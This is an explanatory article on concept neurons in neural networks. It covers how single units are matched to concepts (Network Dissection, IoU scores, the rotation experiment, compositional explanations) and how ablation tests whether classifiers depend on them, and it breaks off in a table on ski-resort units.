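# Concept neurons: finding, testing and editing single units in neural networks

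## What is a neuron in these networks, and what does it mean for one to stand for a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, or units, and each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights, which are the constants in these computations, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides in advance what any single number in the middle layers should mean, but researchers have found that some of them rise when one recognisable thing is present, such as a tree, a quotation or a complaint about a product, and stay low otherwise. A neuron whose number follows one nameable concept in this way is a concept neuron.

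For example, one network learned to draw churches from photographs of church exteriors in which nobody had marked the trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the activity of its units with the output of a separate segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of a picture to a kind of object. Unit 365 in layer4 was active where the picture had trees. Other units matched domes (unit 43), grass (unit 14) and towers (unit 276).

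### Neurons, activations and directions

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron takes every number from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij · a_i + b_j)

Here a_i is the value of neuron i in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and b_j is a constant offset. The activation of neuron j is its value a_j on a given input.

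Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each neuron, also called a channel, therefore produces a grid of activations, one for each position, known as its feature map. The scene classifier in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) has 256 neurons in its fifth convolutional layer, each with a 13 × 13 feature map, so a single picture produces 43,264 activations from those 256 neurons. A tree neuron in such a layer can detect trees anywhere in the picture, and its feature map shows where they are.

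A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron or in several. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identify features with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, for instance 0.8 times neuron 3 minus 0.6 times neuron 10. The simplest case is a single neuron, which has weight one while all the others have weight zero. A network's features need not correspond to single neurons, and much of the later dispute about concept neurons is about how often they do.

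Ablating a neuron means forcing its activation to a neutral value, often zero, while the network runs, and then checking what the output loses. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) also use the neuron's mean over a dataset, and ablate directions as well as whole components. For a direction v of length one and a layer with activations a, directional ablation to zero replaces a with a − (a · v)v, which removes the part of a that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

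### Four kinds of network

A convolutional classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its feature maps shrink from layer to layer until they no longer have separate positions. The last hidden layers of the scene classifier have 4,096 neurons, each with a single activation for the whole picture. Neurons near the input mostly respond to colours and simple lines, while those near the output mostly respond to objects and whole scenes.

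The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) runs the other way, from a random list of numbers to a picture. During training, a second network learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, and the generator's weights are adjusted to make that harder. The activations of any one complete layer determine every pixel, so that layer must already contain the information about where the trees will be. David Bau and colleagues point out that the open question is what form that information takes.

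An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one character or word at a time and carries numbers forward as it goes. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give its update rule, in which ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

c_t = f ⊙ c_(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The vector c is the memory, and h is the part of it that the rest of the network receives. The gates take values between zero and one: f sets how much of the old memory stays, i how much of the new candidate g enters, and o how much of the result passes on. If a cell's gate f stays near one, the cell can hold its value over a long stretch of text. For translation, engineers join two LSTMs into an encoder-decoder, in which the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the target sentence. A neuron in the encoder has one activation for every source word.

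Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer computes a set of numbers from the token's vector, applies a non-linear function to each, and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. Researchers usually call these numbers inside the MLP layers the transformer's neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for neurons because nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes there more natural than a rotated set.

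### Emergent concepts, local codes and distributed codes

A concept neuron is emergent if its concept was not among the labels used in training. The tree unit qualifies because the church generator was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues also examined a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted by object, and found that 15 of the 256 units in one late layer detected dogs. This is less surprising, because ImageNet contains many animals and the classifier was trained to name them.

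The idea that one neuron might stand for one thing is older than any of these systems. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a scheme with one computing element for each entity a local representation, and they observe that its simplicity has led many people to assume it is the best one. In a distributed representation, as Touretzky and Hinton describe it, many units help represent each symbol and each unit helps represent many symbols. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles about the insides of neural networks, borrows four examples from Thorpe (1989), who used coloured shapes to illustrate the range between these two schemes, from local through semi-local and semi-distributed to highly distributed.

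Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the concept. Suppose a network must distinguish four shapes in four colours. A fully local code for the combinations needs sixteen neurons, including one for red circles. A network with four shape neurons and four colour neurons needs only eight. Its code is local for "red", which has its own neuron, but distributed for "red circle", which is represented by two neurons together. Scene classifiers are somewhat similar. A lamp detector can help identify both bedrooms and living rooms, so Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes.

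Researchers have to test real networks to find out how local their representations are. Bau, the first author of *GAN Dissection*, writes in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) that some neurons do seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear counterpart among concepts that people can name. Neurons can also interact in ways that studying them one at a time would miss. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from a transformer that classifies the emotion of short texts. For one sentence about a podcast, changing neuron 700 in layer 10 altered the classification, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

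### Findings of 2014 to 2017

Zhou and colleagues studied a classifier trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene, with no labels for the objects in them. They showed paid annotators the 60 picture segments that activated each unit most. The annotators named a common theme and marked the segments that did not fit it. About 60 percent of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their segments. In the last layer with feature maps, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each lamp unit responding most to a different type of lamp. But 115 of the layer's 256 units detected no object, and the researchers could not say whether these resulted from incomplete learning or represented textures and parts.

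The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurred in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. Training on scenes seems to produce detectors for whatever helps to classify them, which would help explain why the detectors emerge without object labels. The annotation of the units covered only their strongest responses, so it reveals little about what activates them weakly.

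Karpathy and colleagues found comparable units in text. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, and coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. One cell had a high value at the start of each line, which fell until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotations, inside comments, or in the brackets after an "if", and one had a value that rose with the depth of indentation. Training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell kept track of quotations of about 230 characters. They suppose that such cells form on short examples and then carry over to longer ones. Colouring the text shows that a cell's value follows quotations, but not whether the network's predictions depend on the cell.

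The most famous of these early units is the sentiment neuron of Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier on the units to tell positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, OpenAI's post announcing the work, they noticed how few units the classifier used. A threshold on the value of one of these units alone classified 92.30 percent of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. Holding that unit at +1 while the network generated text produced favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, though these sometimes contained a friendly sentence.

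Radford and colleagues took the small gap between the two percentages to suggest that nearly all the sentiment information the model retained was in that one unit. This does not follow, because the other 4,095 units might also hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether they did by deleting the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs, retraining the classifier and measuring its accuracy on four sets of reviews.

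| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's score by less than one point on every dataset but one, where the score rose slightly. On that dataset, classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units beat the sentiment neuron more often than not. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a fresh copy of the network, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, this time with the opposite sign, so the original neuron was not an accident. One neuron stood out as a predictor of sentiment, but the other units carried information about it too. The deletion removed the unit only from a classifier attached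 afterwards, which could rely on other units instead, and left the language model unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that forcing the unit's value changes what the model writes.

In transformers, researchers have mostly located sentiment along directions. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction from a few dozen adjectives, and when they removed it from a transformer, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. The direction mixed many coordinates of the residual stream, but this is expected there and is only weak evidence against sentiment neurons in the MLP layers. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar loss in three more recent language models, where removing random directions of matched size did not cause such a loss. The classifier in that test was trained on intact activations and was not retrained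 after the removal, unlike the one in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, so a larger drop than theirs is unsurprising. The paper claims only that the direction is a cause of successful classification, possibly among others.

### The papers of 2019 and 2020, and three claims to keep apart

The citation "Bau et al. (2019)" can refer to two papers. Both appeared at ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, after circulating as preprints in 2018. In *GAN Dissection*, David Bau and colleagues asked whether an image generator contains neurons that match objects and whether those neurons cause the objects to appear. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) asked whether single neurons affect translation quality, carry grammatical information, and can be used to control the output. In 2020, Olah and colleagues asked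 what researchers would learn about a network if they closely studied its neurons and weights one at a time.

Calling a neuron "a tree neuron" can mean any of three things, and people often wrongly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Saying that a neuron stands for trees can mean that its activation correlates with them, so it is high where there are trees and low elsewhere. Observation alone can establish this.

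Saying that a neuron stands for a concept can mean that it causes a behaviour, so that the network draws fewer trees when the neuron is off and more when it is on. Only an intervention can establish this, since a neuron may be active when the network draws trees without helping to produce them. If turning the neuron off hardly changes the output, the result is harder to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information.

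It can also mean that the neuron represents nothing else. This is the hardest of the three claims to support, because it concerns every input on which the neuron might respond. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a supposed "horse racing" neuron in a language network that turned out to respond to racing in general when researchers generated new contexts for it. A strictly local code also requires that no other neuron represents trees, which is a separate claim. Donnelly and Roegiest refuted that claim for sentiment.

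In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a cell that responds to one concept and nothing else. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for an equivalent in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used emergency-department records and treated each diagnosis code as a concept. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much their activations reveal about whether the code is present, and gave a neuron a higher score the fewer others did as well. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its score for that code divided by the sum of its scores for all codes, so a value of one would mean that the neuron stands out for that code alone. The highest value among the neurons they singled out was 0.73, for congenital malformations. Another neuron reached the maximum score for transport accidents, meaning that no neuron was more informative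 about them, but its selectivity was 0.30 and its result was not statistically significant. Selectivity compares only the diagnosis codes on the list, so even a value near one would not rule out that a neuron also responds to other concepts.

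## How is a neuron in an image classifier matched to a concept?

Naming every unit by eye, as people did in the 2014 study of scene classifiers, takes too long for a large network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a program to compare each unit's feature map with pictures whose contents people have already marked. If a unit is active where the marked lamps are and inactive elsewhere, the program labels it a lamp unit.

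### From a feature map to a score

Bau and colleagues assembled the marked pictures from five existing datasets and called the result Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene, 47 textures and 32 materials. Most labels apply to single pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

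The program runs every Broden picture through the trained classifier and records the feature map of each unit. For each unit k, it then sets a threshold T_k that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across all pictures. Separate thresholds make it possible to compare units even though some have much larger activations than others.

A feature map is much coarser than the picture, so the program enlarges it to the picture's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new positions with weighted averages of the nearest old ones. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k make up the unit's mask, M_k. The program compares this mask with L_c, the set of pixels that have the label c, and computes their intersection over union (IoU):

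IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The sums run over all pictures that have at least one label of the same category as c. A picture from the texture dataset, for instance, has no object labels, so including it could unfairly lower a lamp unit's score.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 200 pixels, lamps cover 300, and the two overlap in 120. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 pixels, so the IoU is 120/380, or about 0.32.

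The program repeats this for every concept and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector. They summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so six units that detect lamps count once.

### What a low score means

An IoU of 0.32 would be unusually high for a real unit. Bau and colleagues' project page shows 30 selected detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

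Scores are low largely because the masks are small. Every unit's mask covers about 0.5 percent of the pixels, whatever the unit responds to. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels, a mask that lies entirely inside the concept still scores only 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. A unit that responds to dogs' faces also scores lower for "dog" because its mask misses the rest of the animal, and the blurred edges of the enlarged feature map lower scores too. So a unit can have a low score even if it is hardly ever strongly active outside its concept.

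But a low score can also mean a poor match. In the lamp example, an overlap of 20 pixels would be enough to pass the cut-off (20/480 is about 0.042), even though nine tenths of the unit's mask would lie outside the lamps. By comparison, a mask made of 0.5 percent of the pixels, scattered at random, would on average score no more than about 0.005 against any concept, however large. A detector's strongest activations therefore coincide with its concept far more often than scattered pixels would. Passing the cut-off does not show that the unit responds only to that concept, or that the classifier uses the unit. David Bau and colleagues tested whether classifiers use such units in a 2020 study.

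The cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

They also checked the labels against human judgement. For this they used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained on 205 kinds of scene. Raters saw 15 pictures for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from the program and others from people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, also sorts the units by kind of concept.

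| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a human description that raters accepted | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| of these, colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| of these, textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| of these, objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human labels accepted in a second check | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
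| Program's labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The program came closest to the human labels in the last layer and did badly in the first, where Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the units well. Some of its errors were close to the human label, as when it chose "crosswalk" for a conv4 unit that people had labelled "horizontal lines". The percentages leave out units without an accepted human description, such as 62 of the 256 in conv5, so they are little help in judging whether the program's labels for those units are meaningful.

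### Results by layer, architecture and training task

The clearest result, shown in the table, is that colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects the later ones. ResNet's last convolutional layer had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but layer size could also explain the ranking, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. The ResNet layer has over 2,000 units, while AlexNet's has 256. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

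Widening a layer seems to increase the number of unique detectors, up to a point. When the researchers tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768, the network's accuracy hardly changed, but it had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. They could not tell whether AlexNet had reached its limit or whether classifying scenes requires no more concepts.

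The training task has a large effect on which concepts the neurons detect. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because objects help to identify scenes. Texture detectors were common and object detectors were rare in networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. A network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions.

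Units can also change their concept when training continues on a new task. After Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. Among the others, one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. A unit's new concept often resembled its old one in colour, texture or shape.

### The rotation experiment

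None of this shows that single neurons are special. A layer with 256 neurons has infinitely many directions, and perhaps most of them would match some concept. A single neuron would then be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Earlier work had reached this conclusion, and Bau and colleagues took it as the default view. The alternative is that training aligns concepts with individual neurons.

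To decide between the two, they rotated the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. If a is the list of 256 activations at one position, the rotated layer has the activations

r = Qa, so that r_j = Σ_i Q_ji · a_i

where Q is a rotation matrix drawn uniformly at random. Each new unit is a mixture of all the old neurons. Suppose a layer had only a tree neuron and a lamp neuron. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one of the new units would be their sum divided by √2, and it would respond to both trees and lamps. Nothing has gone missing, because the opposite rotation recovers the original activations exactly.

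The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. If concepts lay in most directions, the rotated units would have matched about as many concepts as the original units, though different ones. The further the researchers rotated the layer, the fewer detectors it had. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors. The scene classifier lost more, but it also had more to begin with.

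Rotating a layer's activations does not affect accuracy if the network then undoes the rotation. If g is the part of the network after the rotated layer, then g(Qᵀr) = g(a), so the network gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without the inverse rotation being applied first. They froze the lower layers of the classifier for 365 scenes, which was 50.3 percent accurate, and trained new upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones.

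A network can therefore classify scenes equally well without most of its concept neurons, yet ordinary training produces them. One likely reason is that the network replaces negative values with zero in each neuron separately, so it treats neurons differently from other directions. Bau and colleagues also trained AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the network had far fewer detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its layers as it learns.

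The experiment compares neurons only with random directions. A direction chosen to match trees might match them better than any single neuron does. The result is also compatible with many concepts having no neuron of their own in the layer.

### Concepts that are not on the list

The program can only give a unit a label that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept it would miss, and a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair". The program also misses groups of units that represent a concept together.

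Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the list by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers all pixels labelled water or river except the blue ones, and its IoU with a unit's mask is calculated in the same way as for a single label. There are too many formulas to try, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. At each step, they added one more label in every possible way to each of the ten best formulas, then kept the ten best results.

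They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. In some cases the formula corrected a misleading label. Unit 106 was labeled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its best ten-label formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17, so this is a unit for sports fields in general. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for that feature, and a person had to identify it.

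Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69 percent described something coherent. The other 31 percent combined at least some unrelated concepts, so their units would be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look. Raising the limit on formula length can't lower the best score, because the shorter formulas are still available, and an OR can always add another patch of the unit's mask. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can inflate the IoU artificially. Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that start badly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search guaranteed to find the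 best formula that the available labels allow. They count pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because the effect of AND, OR and NOT on the first group is known exactly. They then use the counts to rule out most formulas without computing their IoU. Where concepts overlap, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones.

A unit can also match a concept well without being useful. Mu and Andreas found that the scene classifier was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained units (a correlation of 0.31). But a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs (a correlation of −0.60). Its best-explained units relied on crude shortcuts, such as whether the word "man" occurs in only one of the two sentences.

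Later methods do away with the fixed list and have a language model describe the unit in its own words.

### Weaker activations

Network Dissection uses only the highest 0.5 percent of each unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues defend this strict threshold by arguing that looser ones match units to vaguer concepts. With the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but with a loose one both matched the colour brown. A unit's label therefore depends on the threshold, and a "horse unit" may be weakly active on many brown things that are not horses. *GAN Dissection* later set the threshold for generator units differently.

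La Rosa and colleagues sorted all the non-zero activations of each unit in a ResNet-18 into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate three-label formula for each group. For 93 percent of the units they sampled, the weakest activations matched formulas like "Black OR Blue OR Grey". On untrained networks, the search returned such formulas for activations of every strength. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search produces when the activations carry no specific information. None of the sampled units had a default label in the two strongest groups, which partly justifies concentrating on high activations.

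The default labels also had the best scores. The mean IoU was 0.27 for the weakest activations and 0.09 for the strongest, probably because weak activations and common colours both cover much of a picture, so they overlap easily. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the masks.

Between the extremes, many units changed their concept with activation strength. Unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 percent of units respond to unrelated concepts across all activations, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent for the strongest activations alone. The difference matters only if the classifier uses the weaker activations, and it seems to. If it relied on the strongest activations alone, masking those should change its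 predictions more than masking weaker ones, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports results suggesting that it uses activations of all sizes.

### Matches that arise by chance

For a layer of 256 units, Network Dissection compares 306,432 pairs of unit and concept and keeps the best concept for each unit. Some good matches could be due to chance, and the cut-off of 0.04 isn't based on how often that would happen. A fifth of the unique detectors remained in the rotated layer, which gives a rough idea of the risk. This fraction probably overstates the risk, because mixtures of informative neurons are still informative.

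One remedy is to test each label on new pictures. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) did this for 64 neurons in a late layer of a classifier for ten kinds of scene. Each of these neurons has one activation per picture, so there are no masks to compare. For each neuron, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20 percent. A program then searched for a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. It used the objects marked in the pictures and a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia, so it could choose more general terms than the annotators had, but it still depended on what they had marked.

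Sen Sarma and colleagues then downloaded up to 100 pictures from Google Images for each label. They tested the label on the larger part of this set and confirmed it if at least 80 percent of those pictures activated the neuron. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed. On the remaining pictures, 29 of the 32 responded significantly more to their own concept than to pictures found with other labels, when chance would account for one or two at most. But a neuron can pass the test without being specific to its concept. The fence neuron had a median activation of 3.07 on fences and 1.61 on the other pictures, so it is often active when there is no fence. The crosswalk neuron was more specific, with a median of 3.20 on crosswalks and zero on the other pictures.

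Another remedy is to calculate how likely a score is to arise by chance. Knauer and Rodner derived this probability for the selectivity score they used in their search for grandmother cells in a network for tabular data, described above. If a neuron has no real preference among C concepts, the probability that its selectivity for a given concept is at least s is (1 − s)^(C−1). With 20 concepts and a selectivity of 0.3, this is about 0.001. But 2,304 neurons and 20 concepts make 46,080 pairs, so about 50 of them would reach 0.3 by chance. After correcting for the number of pairs, Knauer and Rodner found that the pair they singled out was significant in only two of their four prediction tasks.

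Their formula assumes that scores for different concepts are independent, which is doubtful for diagnoses that often occur together. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) avoids this assumption by shuffling the sets of diagnoses among emergency visits, keeping each set intact, and recomputing all the scores. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score in the whole network gets when neurons and diagnoses have no real connection. An actual score counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly associated with specific concepts. The test is strict enough to miss weak associations, and results from a network for hospital records are weak evidence of how common concept neurons are in image classifiers. The same method would work for image classifiers if it swapped whole label masks between pictures,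 which would preserve the shapes of objects and the tendency of neighbouring pixels to share a label.

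## Does a classifier depend on its concept neurons?

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on its concept neurons by ablating them and measuring how much worse it performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ran this test on three image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Ablating the units most selective for one class did no more damage than ablating the others, and in one network it tended to do less. They warned that trying to understand networks through such units may be misleading.

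### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes that the network had learned to name, not for concepts from a list like Broden. For each unit, they computed the mean activation on the pictures of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these means and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

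A unit that averages 6 on waterfalls and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit equally active on all classes and 1 for a unit active on only one class.

The three networks were a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero (in a convolutional layer, its whole feature map) and recorded how much the network's error on test pictures rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, almost entirely because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units also did no more harm than removing others.

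Other results also seemed to show that networks that generalise well rely less on single units. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

But class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a unit is a concept neuron. Suppose a unit detects trees perfectly, and its average activation is 6 on 120 of 365 kinds of scene and zero on the rest. Its class selectivity is only about 0.51, because trees occur in so many kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they used mutual information instead, which gives a unit credit for information about several classes. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as trees, and they say it is unclear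 whether their findings extend to such selectivity.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. Suppose a classifier for 365 kinds of scene is tested on equally many pictures of each. If removing one unit lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point would look more than three times as important, although no class suffers much.

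When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to waterfalls from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, while overall accuracy went from 50.6 to 50.4 percent. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

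Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit will always turn up some large losses. To check for this, the researchers also ablated random directions. The worst-hit class lost less than when they ablated actual units, so picking the worst-hit class does not explain the whole effect.

Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Units with a high IoU for some concept showed the same pattern more weakly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to concepts such as beds being useful for several classes. They also trained a simple model to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's IoU with each concept. It was right for 38.67 percent of units in networks not used to train it. A unit's concept therefore only partly indicates what the classifier uses the unit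 for.

Zhou and colleagues' reply about averaging over classes is more convincing for networks with hundreds of classes than for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which have only ten. With ten classes, a 50-point loss on one would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be hard to miss.

The effect of removing class-selective units also depends on their depth in the network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, choosing either the most class-selective units first or units at random. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, but more in the last group. Object detectors are most common in late layers, so a classifier would be expected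 to depend on them there.

Ablation has shown similar specialisation in other networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that setting 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz to zero affected how an audio network classified musical genres, while removing randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

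Removing several units does far more damage than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing units at random made almost no difference.

### Removing the units for ski resorts

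In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what the important units detect. They studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They matched units to concepts by IoU, as in the 2017 method, but used a segmentation network to label the pictures and set each unit's mask to cover 1 percent of positions instead of 0.5. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as airplanes and heads, had more than one unit.

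Unit 150, for example, matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as runways and hangars. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a threshold on its highest activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else).

Bau and colleagues then set each unit to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on training pictures, then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on separate pictures, so a lucky ranking could not inflate the result. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. The researchers also tested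 the network without the top 20 units, and with only those 20, removing the other 492.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 kinds of scene (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
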